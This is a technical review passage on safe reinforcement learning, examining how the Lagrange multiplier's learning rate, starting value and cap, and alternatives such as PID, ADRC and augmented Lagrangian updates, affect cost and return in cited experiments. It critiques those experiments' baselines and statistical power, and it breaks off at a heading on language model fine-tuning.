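An appendix to Tetteh and Fleming's paper compares the default multiplier learning rate with twice that rate in FormulaOne. Each entry is the cost in the last epoch, averaged over three runs.

| Weight of the CLIP term in the multiplier's update | η = 0.035 | η = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.7 | 33.0 (no CLIP bonus in the reward) |
| 0.01 | 40.2 | 20.1 (images scored every fourth step) |
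| 0.03 | 41.4 (images scored every fourth step) | 29.8 (images scored every fourth step) |

Cost is lower at the doubled learning rate in every row, as one would expect if the default is too slow for 50 epochs. But the runs compared in the first two rows also differ in reward, scoring interval or both. In the last row, where both are the same, cost falls from 41.4 to 29.8.

This difference is weak evidence that the learning rate matters. Another set of runs used the default rate, scored images every fourth step and set the weight of the CLIP term to 0 instead of 0.03. The term has almost no effect on λ, so this set practically repeats the one that ended at 41.4, yet it ended at 27.5. That gap of 13.9 is larger than the 11.6 between the two learning rates.

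The two sets at η = 0.07 with CLIP scores also nearly repeat each other. The default rate has average costs of 41.4 and 27.5, and the doubled rate has 29.8 and 20.1. These pairs average 34.5 and 25.0, which slightly favours the faster multiplier. The lowest figure, 20.1, is below the limit of 25, but two of its three runs exceeded that limit, so the third must have ended at about 10 or lower.

The sweep cannot show how a faster multiplier affects return, because the logged return includes the CLIP bonus, which accounts for about 63.5 of the 63.8 points in the default runs.

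### Two baselines and opposite conclusions

The same paper shows how much a comparison can depend on the choice of baseline. Tetteh and Fleming compared their method with two sets of ordinary PPO-Lagrangian runs in FormulaOne, both without CLIP scores. They used the same 20 test episodes per run and counted an episode as a catastrophe if its cost exceeded 100, four times the limit.

| | First baseline | Second baseline | CLIP method |
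|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value λ0 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Maximum passes over each batch | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Runs | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Catastrophes | 2.5% | 18.3% | 8.0% |
| Episodes above the limit | 17.5% | 26.7% | 18.0% |
| Average cost over 50 episodes per run | 10.7 | 108.6 | 22.1 |

The CLIP method's catastrophe rate is 5.5 percentage points higher than the first baseline's and 10.3 points lower than the second's. Tetteh and Fleming consider the first comparison fairer because that baseline's settings match their method's, and they conclude that the experiment is uninformative about safety.

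The starting value probably does not explain the gap between the baselines. Under Adam, a multiplier that starts at 0 reaches 0.035 after a first violation, and one that starts at 0.001 reaches 0.036, a difference of less than 3 percent of a single step. This difference can still change the course of an individual run by chance, but it should not make training systematically safer.

The number of passes is a more plausible cause. With up to 40 passes over each batch instead of 10, the policy can adapt further to each new value of λ before the multiplier changes again. In the spring equation, this raises the policy's speed relative to the multiplier's without changing η. The random seeds also differed, and chance alone could explain much of the gap. The rates of 2.5 and 18.3 percent correspond to one catastrophe in 40 episodes and 11 in 60. The three runs of the second baseline, which differed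 only in their seed, had costs of 19.7, 43.2 and 104.4 in the last training epoch.

The reported cost also depends on which epochs are averaged. The first baseline's training cost was 20.9 in the last epoch, within the limit, but averaged 41.4 over the last ten. A PID version of the multiplier was steadier, at 22.8 in the last epoch and 22.3 over the last ten, though with three runs the researchers do not claim that it is better.

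FormulaOne has another weakness as a test of multiplier settings. In 1,000 test episodes, no agent completed even the first of the track's seven stages. Across six methods, average cost rose almost in proportion to the distance driven, with a correlation of 0.98. An agent can therefore lower its cost by barely moving, so a multiplier setting that looks safer may only have kept the car nearly still.

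MetaDrive gives a better idea of how much results vary under fixed settings. On its hardest level, Tetteh and Fleming trained ten PPO-Lagrangian agents that differed only in their seeds. Across agents, the share of test episodes that were catastrophes ranged from 14 to 60 percent, with a standard deviation of 12.2 percentage points. If two multiplier settings both had this spread, a comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least about 20 points with three runs per setting, or about 11 points with ten.

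## Controlled experiments on the multiplier's learning rate and starting value

*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the study cited above, compared a well-chosen fixed multiplier with a learned one in Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. The comparison shows what happens when the learned λ starts low and has to increase.

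In four tasks, a point-shaped robot had to circle, reach goals, press buttons or push a box, with a cost limit of 25. For each task, the researchers trained PPO-Lagrangian with 25 fixed multipliers for 10 million steps, using ten seeds. They treated the value at which the smoothed cost curve crossed the limit as the best fixed multiplier. The learned multiplier used OmniSafe's default update with λ0 = 0.001 and η = 0.035.

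In the circle and goal tasks, the learned multiplier led to the same final return and cost as the best fixed one. In the button and push tasks it led to a higher return, although the push runs had not fully converged. With a learned multiplier, the agent first pursued reward and then corrected its behaviour to meet the limit, whereas with the fixed one it was more cautious during training and its return rose more gradually. Starting the learned multiplier low therefore increased early violation but did not reduce final return in any of the four tasks.

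### Why a learned multiplier can beat the best fixed one

In theory, with a zero duality gap, a learned multiplier should not outperform a fixed one set to λ*. Any advantage must come from imperfect training or from an imperfect choice of the fixed value.

Spoor and colleagues found an almost linear relationship between return and cost in all four tasks, which makes a fixed multiplier hard to choose. If each unit of allowed cost adds s to the return, the Lagrangian equals a constant plus (s − λ)J_C. The best policy then incurs as much cost as it can when λ is slightly below s, and avoids cost when λ is slightly above s. At λ = s every level of cost is equally good, so no fixed multiplier can hold cost at the limit of 25. A learned multiplier can, because it changes whenever cost moves away from the limit.

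However, the spring equation predicts oscillation when the trade-off is linear, and the learned multipliers in these tasks did oscillate noticeably. This is consistent with the prediction, but the study had no task with a strongly curved trade-off for comparison, so it did not test the prediction.

The March 2026 revision extended the study to eight tasks and two cost limits. Neither the fixed multiplier nor either of two update rules was consistently best, and their ranking depended on the cost limit. This is compatible with the first version, which found an advantage for learned multipliers in only two of four tasks. The dependence on the limit is also plausible, because the trade-off curve in the revision's circle task bends sharply at a cost of about 20. At such a bend, many different multipliers lead to about the same cost, so a fixed value can work well. On a straight stretch, a small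 error in the fixed value can change the cost a lot.

The revision also raised the starting value from 0.001 to 1. With the division by 1 + λ, cost then starts with half of the total weight, which should shorten the early phase in which the agent mainly pursues reward. The first version attributed the learned multiplier's advantage to this phase. Comparing the two versions does not isolate the effect of λ0, because the revision also rescaled the cost gradient and trained for 35 million steps. Neither version varied λ0 or η separately.

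The first version did vary the cost limit, from 10 to 200, and cost approached the limit in every case. But in Tetteh and Fleming's FormulaOne runs, limits of 15, 25 and 35 led to nearly the same cost. Both experiments used the default η = 0.035, which can be too slow for the 50 epochs of the FormulaOne runs but adequate for the 500 epochs of the first version's runs.

### A comparison of update rules that is also a test of speed

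Spoor and colleagues also compared the default update with a PI controller, which adds a term proportional to the current violation. They trained both with six seeds, for longer than in the first comparison. In the table, "best return" is the highest return reached while cost was within the limit. The violation columns give the share of steps with cost above the limit, counted from when a run first reached the limit.

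| Task | Largest fixed λ tried | Best return, default | Best return, PI | Violations, default | Violations, PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 46.99 | 47.82 | 44.7% | 17.3% |
| Push | 3 | 3.04 | 3.63 | 20.8% | 2.2% |
| Goal | 7.5 | 18.76 | limit never reached | 47.3% | limit never reached |
| Button | 8 | 5.23 | 4.17 | 24.4% | 26.6% |

Both of the controller's gains were 0.0001. At a violation of 25, the proportional term therefore adds only 0.0025 to λ, so the controller behaves almost like a plain projected update with η = 0.0001. The summed violation must reach 10,000 to bring λ to 1, which takes 400 epochs (8 million steps) at a steady violation of 25. Adam with η = 0.035 reaches λ = 1 in 29 epochs.

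This difference in speed probably explains why the PI controller failed on the goal task. Fifteen of the 25 fixed values tried there lie between 4 and 7.5, which suggests that λ* is in that range. At a steady violation of 25, the controller would need 1,600 epochs, or 32 million steps, to raise λ even to 4. The failure is therefore only weak evidence against PI control in general.

The other tasks fit the same explanation. The slow controller did better in the circle and push tasks, where the researchers searched for λ* among small values, and worse in the button task, where they searched up to 8. A low learning rate seems to reduce later swings if λ needs to change only a little, but it can leave the constraint unenforced if λ needs to change a lot. Four tasks with one setting each are too few to establish this pattern.

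The violation columns are also biased toward the slow controller, because they exclude violations from before a run first reaches the limit, when a slow multiplier should do worst.

### Sweeps of the learning rate

Zhang and colleagues based their advice to keep η far below the policy's learning rate on a sensitivity study in which they varied η for two algorithms. The first was a Lagrangian method with a single multiplier, which they tested on a task where a robot must stay below a speed limit. The second was Feasible Actor-Critic, which uses a neural network to output a separate λ for every state, and which they tested in the driving simulator MetaDrive. Both algorithms reuse stored experience, and the main experiments used five seeds.

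Oscillations in λ caused visible deviations in the learning curves of both algorithms, and raising η could degrade performance dramatically. The effect was stronger for the multiplier network, but the two sweeps used different tasks, so the difference could partly be due to MetaDrive.

The researchers' default η of 0.00001 can raise λ in far fewer environment steps than OmniSafe's default of 0.035. An unconstrained agent broke the speed limit in about 95 percent of steps. With the discount factor of 0.99, that gives a predicted total cost of about 95, against a cost limit of 0.1. Under the plain update in the paper, each update then raises λ by 0.00095, so λ reaches 1 after about 1,050 updates, or about 1,050 environment steps if the program updates λ at every step. PPO-Lagrangian with OmniSafe's defaults and 20,000 steps per epoch takes 580,000 steps to reach the same value. An η of 0.035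 in the researchers' program would raise λ by more than 3 in a single update.

Zhang and colleagues do not explain in detail why the multiplier network was more sensitive, but a possible reason is that each update changes many weights at once, and their effects on the output add up. If the last layer receives 256 inputs of about 0.5 each, a plain gradient step on its 256 weights and bias moves the raw output for that state 65 times as far as the same step would move a single stored number. With Adam, the factor is 129. A learning rate that is moderate for a single number can therefore be very high for a network.

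A network also shares its weights between states, so raising λ in one state raises it in similar ones. In some states no policy can avoid a violation, and the correct multiplier there is infinite. Zhang and colleagues mention that such states can cause numerical problems. As λ grows in these states, it could also grow in states where the agent could still have earned reward.

At its default learning rate, Feasible Actor-Critic's network ended with fewer violations than the single multiplier in both comparisons. On the speed task, it violated the constraint in 1.1 percent of steps, compared with 27.2 percent for the single multiplier, and had a higher return. In MetaDrive, the figures were 0.7 and 1.9 percent, but the network's success rate was slightly lower. The single multiplier's violation rate on the speed task averaged 8.0 percent over all of training, so its violations occurred disproportionately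 late, which a slow start cannot explain.

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) introduces a method that adds an immediate penalty whenever cost exceeds the limit, and compares it with PPO-Lagrangian on navigation and locomotion tasks at four values of η. For CSPO, η mostly affected the course of training and had little influence on final performance. PPO-Lagrangian's stability depended more on η, and its cost oscillated more. These results support tuning η for PPO-Lagrangian, but they do not show that lower values are generally better.

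Even at the default η of 0.035, PPO-Lagrangian was slow to bring cost back under the limit in the main experiments. Once cost exceeded the limit, it stayed above it for an average of 5 epochs in a button-pressing task and 26 in a task with a running robot. At that rate, Adam raises λ by only about 0.9 in 26 epochs.

### When a high learning rate is worse for both return and safety

The trade-off described in the common advice, that a high η reduces return and a low η reduces safety, may not hold when cost oscillates. If cost alternates between 5 and 45 around a limit of 25, as in the theory section's example, half of the policies exceed the limit.

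These swings also reduce return if the trade-off between return and cost is curved. For example, if the highest return at cost d is √d, a steady policy at the limit earns 5, while the alternating policies earn 2.24 and 6.71, an average of 4.47. Oscillation therefore loses 11 percent of the return without making the agent safer. With a linear trade-off, oscillation would still cause violations but would not change the average return.

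Stooke and colleagues nevertheless found that raising η reduced oscillations in cost, and that return fell only at the highest rates. A delay in the cost estimates may explain why Zhang and colleagues saw the opposite. Stooke and colleagues updated λ from the costs of newly collected episodes, whereas Zhang and colleagues used a critic's predictions, which take time to catch up with a changed policy. Such a delay can make oscillations grow when η is high, as the theory section showed. No experiment has varied η and the delay together, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

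An ablation in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows the importance of how fast the multiplier learns relative to the rest of the system. The paper's algorithm learns a function that estimates the probability of a future violation from each state. The agent minimizes cost where this probability is high and maximizes reward subject to a learned multiplier where it is low. The convergence proof requires this estimator to learn more slowly than the policy but faster than the multiplier.

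The researchers changed the function's learning rate but not the multiplier's. Return fell whether they raised or lowered the rate, and the agent became too conservative. They suggest that λ may become very large if the function learns too slowly. The algorithm's update rule makes this plausible, because each increase in λ is proportional to the estimated probability of staying safe, so states where a violation is unavoidable keep raising λ until the function recognizes them. λ can therefore rise too fast even when η is unchanged.

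### Capping the multiplier

An upper cap on λ limits how far it can overshoot. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, tested their algorithm FOCOPS with caps of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, and with no cap. They used six simulated robots, each of which had to stay below half the speed of an unconstrained agent. A cap of 2 worked best, but removing the cap lowered performance by only 0.3 percent on average.

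Even this small loss may be overstated, because the researchers picked the best of six settings on the same tasks, and the best setting's lead in such a comparison is usually partly due to chance. A cap has no effect unless λ reaches it, so the similar performance suggests that λ seldom went far above 2 in these tasks. The result therefore does not show that caps are harmless in general.

Capping the multiplier below what a task needs can let cost far exceed the limit. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested caps of 2, 5 and 10 for an algorithm that learns from a fixed dataset. With a cap of 2, average cost was more than 8 times the limit in a task with a circling car and more than 13 times the limit in one with a circling drone. A cap of 5 reduced the drone's cost to 0.23 times the limit, and a cap of 10 reduced it to zero. In tasks where cost was already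 low, such as one with a four-legged robot, a high cap could reduce reward.

A cap therefore has to lie above λ*, which is unknown before training. If it is set too low, the constraint can be impossible to enforce, whatever η and λ0 are. FOCOPS's result supports leaving the cap out or setting it high, since doing so barely hurt performance.

### The starting value

According to Safety-Gymnasium's tuning guidance, a high starting value makes the agent safer early in training but may impede the task, while a low one delays safe behaviour. The comparison between learned and fixed multipliers supports this indirectly. Agents trained under the best fixed value from the first step were more cautious early on, and in the button and push tasks they ended with a lower return. However, the fixed multiplier also could not adapt later, which may have contributed to these results.

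*SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot-control models inside a learned simulation, also compares an adaptive cost weight with one fixed at an arbitrary starting value. In one object-manipulation task, both weights started at 0.3. With the adaptive weight, the robot completed the task in 60 percent of trials and did so safely in 48 percent. With the fixed weight, the figures were 68 and 46 percent. The share of completed trials that were safe was therefore 80 percent with adaptation and 68 percent without it, although the overall rate of safe completion hardly differed.

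Belouadah and colleagues tested four starting values, λ0, from 0.001 to 0.1. For PPO-Lagrangian, high values often led to overly conservative policies, while low values could cause long constraint violations or oscillating cost. CSPO reached similar final results for starting values from 0.001 to 0.05. At 0.1, it was too cautious early on, earned a lower return and kept its cost below the limit.

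These results match the guidance, but their size is surprising for PPO-Lagrangian. If the agent is above the limit and Adam moves λ by η per epoch, a higher starting value only makes λ reach a given value sooner. The table shows how many epochs sooner, compared with starting at 0.001.

| η | Head start with λ0 = 0.1 | Head start with λ0 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.035 | 3 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 100 |
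| 0.001 | 99 | 999 |

At the default η of 0.035, starting at 0.1 saves three epochs in a run of 500. The effect would be even smaller with plain gradient steps. If the agent instead starts below the limit, Adam removes the extra 0.1 within about three epochs. A lasting effect would therefore require those few epochs to change how the policy develops, for instance by discouraging movement before the robot has learned its task. However, because of the division by 1 + λ, a multiplier of 0.1 gives cost only 9 percent of the total weight.

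Chance is another possible explanation. In the paper's main experiments, with five seeds and a fixed λ0, PPO-Lagrangian's return had a 95 percent confidence interval of 607 ± 475 on a hopping robot and 1,841 ± 447 on a running one. With this much variation, one starting value can easily look better than another by chance.

A simpler explanation for CSPO's caution at λ0 = 0.1 is that the loss in the paper multiplies the cost advantage, but not the reward advantage, by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, that factor is 100. If the code follows this formula, a multiplier of 0.1 in CSPO has the same effect as a multiplier of 10 in PPO-Lagrangian without the division by 1 + λ. The same λ0 would then give CSPO a much heavier starting penalty than PPO-Lagrangian, so the two sets of curves would not be directly comparable.

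Achiam and colleagues' test with λ0 = 1,000 remains the clearest case of a high starting value reducing return. A multiplier that starts so far above its target takes a long time to come down, a delay that starting at 0.1 avoids. The range from about 0.5 to 10 matters most for PPO-Lagrangian because many values of λ* fall there, but no published sweep seems to cover it.

Belouadah and colleagues also varied λ0 and η one at a time. A joint sweep would be more informative, because testing only one learning rate can make the starting value look either irrelevant or decisive. In the table, starting λ at 1 saves ten epochs at η = 0.1 and more epochs than a typical run contains at η = 0.001.

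### Cost limits at or near zero

The learning rate and starting value have longer-lasting effects when the cost limit is close to zero. A plain gradient step can lower λ by at most the learning rate η times the cost limit. With a limit of 25, λ can fall about as fast as a moderate violation raises it. In Zhang and colleagues' speed task, the limit was 0.1 and the violation could reach about 95, so undoing one update at the maximum violation takes about 950 updates with zero cost.

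With a limit of exactly zero, λ can never fall, because cost is never negative. Ten epochs of plain gradient steps at an average cost of 40 and η = 0.035 would add 14 to λ permanently. Adam cannot lower λ either, since it never receives a negative violation. Paternain and colleagues' theorem does not apply, because no policy can satisfy a limit of zero with a margin, and a finite λ* may not exist.

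Two experiments with a cost limit of zero had poor results. In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, PPO-Lagrangian had few violations but a return close to zero. Zhang and colleagues trained three algorithms, including PPO-Lagrangian, to balance a pole on a cart. None improved its return, and all still incurred cost. One of the three, Constrained Policy Optimization, recalculates its penalty at every update instead of accumulating it, so a multiplier that cannot fall is not the only cause.

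When the cost limit is zero, later epochs cannot repair the loss of return that a high λ0 or η causes. If a task tolerates even a few units of cost per episode, setting the limit to that amount allows λ to come back down after an overshoot.

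## Tests of update rules meant to need less tuning

Because good values of η and λ0 differ between tasks, several researchers have replaced the plain update with rules that are meant to work with a wider range of settings. Each rule has its own settings, so it saves work only if those are easier to choose than η. A fair test also requires tuning the plain update as much as its replacement.

### PID control

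FSRL's default rule, described earlier, is a version of the PID controller that Stooke and colleagues introduced for multipliers. It adds a proportional, an integral and a derivative term:

λ = max(0, K_P g + K_I I + K_D D).

Here g is the violation, I is its running sum, and D is any recent rise in cost. The gain K_I corresponds to η in the plain update.

The spring equation from the theory section shows why the proportional term helps. With a proportional gain β, the multiplier follows λ′ = α(x − d) + βx′, and cost follows

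x″ + (a + β)x′ + α(x − d) = 0.

Friction increases from a to a + β while the stiffness stays the same. For a = β = 1, critical damping moves from α = 0.25 to α = 1, so the multiplier's learning rate can be four times as high without causing oscillation.

Once cost settles at the limit, the proportional term is zero and the integral term alone must equal λ*. Even with a proportional term, violations must therefore add up to at least λ*/K_I, as they must for a plain update that starts at zero. With a slow integral (α = 0.05), the proportional term halves the violation almost at once, but the other half takes about twice as long to fade. Compared with the same update without the proportional term, the total violation is the same in a long run and lower in a run that ends early.

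Stooke and colleagues varied K_I from about 0.0001 to 0.1 or more on four Safety Gym tasks, with K_P at 0, 0.25 and 1 and four runs per setting. They added up all violations above the limit during training. On every task, both nonzero values of K_P lowered this total when K_I was below 0.1. At higher K_I, the integral term dominated. On a goal task with a four-legged robot, some settings with a proportional term achieved a combination of high return and low total violation that no value of K_I achieved alone. This is good evidence that sensitivity to η fell, because the sweep included the plain update (K_P = 0) and the benefit did not depend on a single value of K_P.

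There is less evidence for the derivative term, since the researchers did not sweep K_D. In the spring equation, a derivative term that responds to both rises and falls in cost acts like extra mass and makes oscillation more likely, but theirs opposes only rises. This version removed overshoot in a button task, and when they raised the cost limit partway through training on two other tasks, cost climbed towards the new limit more gradually.

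PID control also adds settings. In addition to setting the three gains, Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional and derivative terms with moving averages and measured cost increases over 15 iterations. Like η, all three gains depend on the units of reward. Stooke and colleagues also scaled costs by 1/10. If this scaling applies to both the controller and the policy, their K_I of 0.01 corresponds to only 0.0001 for raw costs, so the gains might not work if copied into another program.

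Later comparisons were less favourable to PID. Spoor and colleagues, who were not proposing an update rule of their own, concluded from the comparison described earlier that PID updates need careful tuning. Dai, Ji and colleagues used PID as a baseline on eight tasks in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Both PID and the plain Lagrangian method kept average cost within every limit, but PID earned less return on five tasks. When a simulated car had to reach goals, for example, PID earned 15.5 and the plain method earned 28.1. These results are compatible with the sweeps, because adding a proportional term to a given K_I can help even though three untuned gains can still do worse than a reasonable η.

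### A policy learning rate that depends on the multiplier

Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the policy's learning rate p instead of the multiplier's. They propose a linear and a quadratic rule:

p = H1/(λ + H2) or p = H1/(λ + H2)².

The idea came from runs with fixed multipliers on a task where a car has to drive fast within boundaries. At λ = 1, a policy learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003, and at λ = 5 the reverse was true. A larger λ can make the Lagrangian's gradient change more abruptly, which requires shorter steps. The formulas minimize two bounds on the error left after one policy step. Their derivation assumes that the Lagrangian is strongly convex in the policy's parameters, which the researchers acknowledge is generally false in reinforcement learning.

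With their settings for PPO (H1 = 0.001 and H2 = 3), the linear rule lowers p from 0.00033 at λ = 0 to 0.000125 at λ = 5. Their loss also divides the objective by 1 + λ, which the derivation leaves out. Under plain gradient steps, this division would slow the policy further. Even if Adam cancels the division, the policy slows as λ grows while the multiplier does not. According to the spring equation, this favours oscillation.

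Chen and colleagues tested the rules in Bullet-Safety-Gym, where a ball or a car had to run within boundaries or drive in circles. They used a cost limit of 10 and five seeds, and compared the rules with four constant learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.001. Both rules did better than every constant rate on the two circle tasks and about as well as the best one on the two running tasks. They used the same H1 and H2 on all four tasks. For DDPG, an algorithm that reuses stored experience, they tripled H1 and raised H2, so the settings did not carry over between algorithms.

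A sensitivity test on the car's running task multiplied the constant rate and H1 by each of eight factors from 0.2 to 4. The table summarizes the eight settings for each rule, with five runs per setting.

| Policy learning rate | Average return | Standard deviation across settings | Average cost | Settings with cost above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 514 | 41 | 9.0 | 3 |
| Linear rule | 529 | 16 | 11.0 | 4 |
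| Quadratic rule | 531 | 15 | 9.9 | 3 |

With the adaptive rules, return became less sensitive to tuning, but constraint satisfaction did not improve. Most of the gap in return comes from the smallest constant rate, 0.00005, which gave a return of 421. Without that setting, the constant rates average 527. The adaptive rules also started from higher rates, a third higher for the linear rule and two thirds higher for the quadratic one, which may be why the smallest factor reduced their return less.

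Every run used FSRL's default PID gains for the multiplier, so the study compares ways of setting the policy's learning rate and cannot show whether η or λ0 becomes easier to choose.

### Estimating the disturbance

Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) is a method from control engineering that estimates unmodelled influences and cancels them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, apply it to the multiplier. They model the acceleration of cost as

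x″ = f − λ,

where the disturbance f stands for everything else that moves cost, such as reward learning and noise. A program cannot measure f directly, but it can infer f from the observed changes in cost and the λ it applied. The observer is a running estimate f̂ that follows f at a speed set by the gain ω:

f̂′ = ω(f − f̂).

The multiplier then cancels the estimated disturbance and corrects the remaining error (negative values become zero):

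λ = k1(x − r) + k2(x′ − r′) + f̂ − r″.

Here r is a moving target that starts at the current cost and approaches the limit at a speed set by a third parameter, c_r. Suppose cost starts 40 above the limit, with no initial trend. At the paper's main setting, c_r = 0.1, the target is still 16 above the limit after 20 time units (epochs, if the program updates λ once per epoch). ADRC therefore allows some early violation by design. If the agent starts at a cost of 5 under a limit of 25, the target begins at 5 and reaches only about 10 after ten units. ADRC then penalizes the agent for costs that the real limit allows.

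Writing out f̂ turns the formula into a PID controller with K_P = k1 + ωk2, K_I = ωk1 and K_D = k2 + ω, applied to the distance from r. If r = d and ω is constant, this is ordinary PID, and setting K_P = K_D = 0 gives the plain update. The convergence proof requires k1 and k2 to be positive, so it does not cover the plain update, because K_P can be zero only if k2 is negative. It also does not cover the paper's PID baseline, where K_P = 0.1 and K_I = K_D = 0.01 correspond to a k2 of about −0.08.

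The claim that ADRC needs less tuning is based on the program setting ω automatically, above a lower bound that it estimates from fluctuations in cost. One part of the bound is (L − k1)/k2, where L is the largest ratio so far between a change in the acceleration of cost and the change in cost. With the default k1 = 0.1 and k2 = 0.01, an L of 1 requires ω above 90, which makes the integral gain at least 9, or 900 times the PID baseline's. Noisy costs can easily produce such a ratio, so ADRC may work largely by applying much higher gains.

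The main PPO experiments used five seeds, 4 million steps and a cost limit of 25. The table gives the share of training episodes that exceeded the limit and the average cost over all of training.

| Task | Violations: plain | PID | ADRC | Average cost: plain | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, buttons | 89.8% | 85.1% | 50.2% | 84.1 | 69.0 | 34.2 |
| Car, circle | 46.7% | 52.8% | 21.4% | 33.5 | 31.2 | 18.9 |
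| Racing car, goals | 80.9% | 72.3% | 47.1% | 54.2 | 49.0 | 30.1 |
| Racing car, box pushing | 57.9% | 70.8% | 47.3% | 35.5 | 49.7 | 29.4 |

ADRC had the fewest violations on all four tasks. The spread between seeds was 13 to 25 percentage points, so the gap between ADRC and the plain update is convincing on the first three tasks but not on the last. The results for the other base algorithms are harder to use because three sets of numbers given for the car's pushing task in the main text appear under its goal task in the appendix, and two of them have the plain and PID rows swapped.

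The researchers did not tune the baselines for each task, and the plain update used λ0 = 0.001 and η = 0.035 throughout. If it used OmniSafe's default Adam optimizer, λ took 29 of about 200 epochs to reach 1, whereas PID's integral term alone adds 0.25 per epoch at a violation of 25. A higher η for the plain update might have narrowed the gap.

The sensitivity tests do not show that ADRC is easy to tune. For PPO on the car's pushing task, the violation rate was 86 percent at k1 = 1, 16 percent at 0.1 and 43 percent at 0.01, compared with 46 percent for the plain update and 67 percent for PID. Raising c_r from 0.1 to 0.15 increased the rate from 16 to 57 percent, but at 0.2 it was only 12 percent. Such an erratic effect is probably mostly chance. Before rounding, all the violation rates in these sweeps are multiples of 1/4,000, which is consistent with a single run of 4,000 episodes. The default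 setting's 16 percent is also far below its average of 42 percent across five seeds on the same task.

Zhang and colleagues use a similar sweep to argue that PID is sensitive to its derivative gain. Lowering K_D from 0.01 to 0.001 raised average cost from 35 to 121. But when cost jumps by 20, the derivative term adds at most 0.2 to λ with K_D at 0.01 and 0.02 with K_D at 0.001. A difference this small is unlikely to have such a large effect, and an unlucky run is the simpler explanation.

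An ablation fits the suspicion about high gains. With ω fixed so that the gains matched PID's, violations for PPO on the racing car's goal task rose from 33 percent to either 54 or 65 percent. (Two tables in the paper swap the labels of this variant and the one without the moving target.)

ADRC had a mixed effect on return. On a speed-limited hopping robot, its violation rate during training was 17 percent with PPO and 1 percent with TRPO, compared with 40 and 39 percent for PID. Its average return during training was also lower than PID's, by 15 percent with PPO and 25 percent with TRPO. Its cost averaged 17 and 12, well below the limit of 25, so some of the reduction in violations came from keeping cost lower than the constraint required. In a separate evaluation of the final policies, however, ADRC had a higher return than PID with both PPO (1,520 against 1,466) and TRPO (1,384 against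 1,038).

### Adding a quadratic penalty

An augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. For one constraint, the method of Dai and colleagues, APPO, minimizes

−J_R + (c/2)[max(0, g + λ/c)² − (λ/c)²],

where c is the penalty factor. Wherever the maximum is positive, this equals −J_R + λg + (c/2)g². The weight on the cost gradient is max(0, λ + cg), so it responds to the current violation as well as to λ. With λ = 1 and c = 0.1, for example, the weight is 2 at 10 above the limit, 1 at the limit and 0.5 at 5 below it. The penalty disappears only at 10 below, so it starts to act before the agent breaks the constraint.

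After the policy update, the multiplier takes the step

λ ← max(0, λ + cg).

The penalty factor is thus also the multiplier's learning rate. In the spring equation, the quadratic penalty raises friction from a to a + c, just as a proportional gain of c does. The quadratic penalty changes with the predicted cost during the policy update itself, whereas a PID controller changes λ once per iteration. Stooke and colleagues point out that, with many policy parameters, the penalty also adds a term that depends on the curvature of the constraint and can reduce damping in some directions.

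Dai and colleagues prove that a finite c is enough for the augmented problem to have the same solutions as the constrained one. That value is not known in advance, so APPO multiplies c by a fixed factor whenever a measure of constraint error exceeds 1/c, a threshold that shrinks as c grows. If the cost estimate has a noise of about 11, as in the earlier example, an agent exactly at the limit would often trigger further increases once c passes about 0.09. The starting value of c, its growth factor, and the units of reward and cost therefore all matter.

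Among the methods that met the limit, APPO had the highest average return on six of the eight tasks above, tied with the plain method on one, and came within 0.6 points of PID's 4,989.8 on the last. Its lead over the plain method was clear for a running four-legged robot (1,063 against 998, with 95 percent intervals of less than 9 points either way). On the Safety Gym tasks, its lead was mostly within the noise. For example, APPO earned 8.6 ± 7.3 in the point robot's button task, and the plain method earned 6.6 ± 8.0. The researchers describe APPO as robust to its penalty factor and to the multiplier's learning rate, but a user still has to set both.

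Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to constraints on every state. As in Feasible Actor-Critic, a neural network outputs a multiplier λ(s) for each state s. Instead of using gradient ascent on the network's weights, their method, ALaM, first calculates where each multiplier should go,

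target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + cF(s)),

where F(s) is the violation predicted from that state. It then trains the network to match these targets by minimizing the squared error, an ordinary supervised regression.

Where the target is positive, the first regression step moves the weights in the same direction as gradient ascent, because the error is cF(s). If the program then holds the target fixed, the methods diverge, since the regression step shrinks as λ(s) approaches the target. They also differ where the target is zero, because regression stops at zero while gradient ascent can overshoot it.

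Zhang and colleagues combined ALaM with soft actor-critic and tested it on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds. It had the best overall combination of return and cost. Soft actor-critic oscillated strongly with a single plain multiplier, and also with a multiplier network trained by gradient ascent. PID and an adaptation of APPO reduced the oscillations but often lowered return. When they kept ALaM's quadratic penalty but replaced the regression with gradient ascent, training oscillated more, which suggests that the regression itself also reduces oscillation.

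ALaM used the same settings for all eight tasks, which is some evidence that they transfer between tasks. But the paper doesn't vary those settings or report the gains used for the PID baseline, so it cannot show that ALaM needs less tuning. The user has to choose a learning rate for the network (here 0.00001), the interval between multiplier updates (200 policy steps), the number of regression steps per update (5), and a growth factor and cap for c (1.01 and 5). If c grows at every update, it rises tenfold in 232 updates. A run of 4 million steps contains about 20,000 updates if the policy takes one step per environment step, so c could be at its cap for nearly all of training. The cap would then act as a fixed learning rate for the targets, which the user would still have to choose.

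## Evidence from language model fine-tuning

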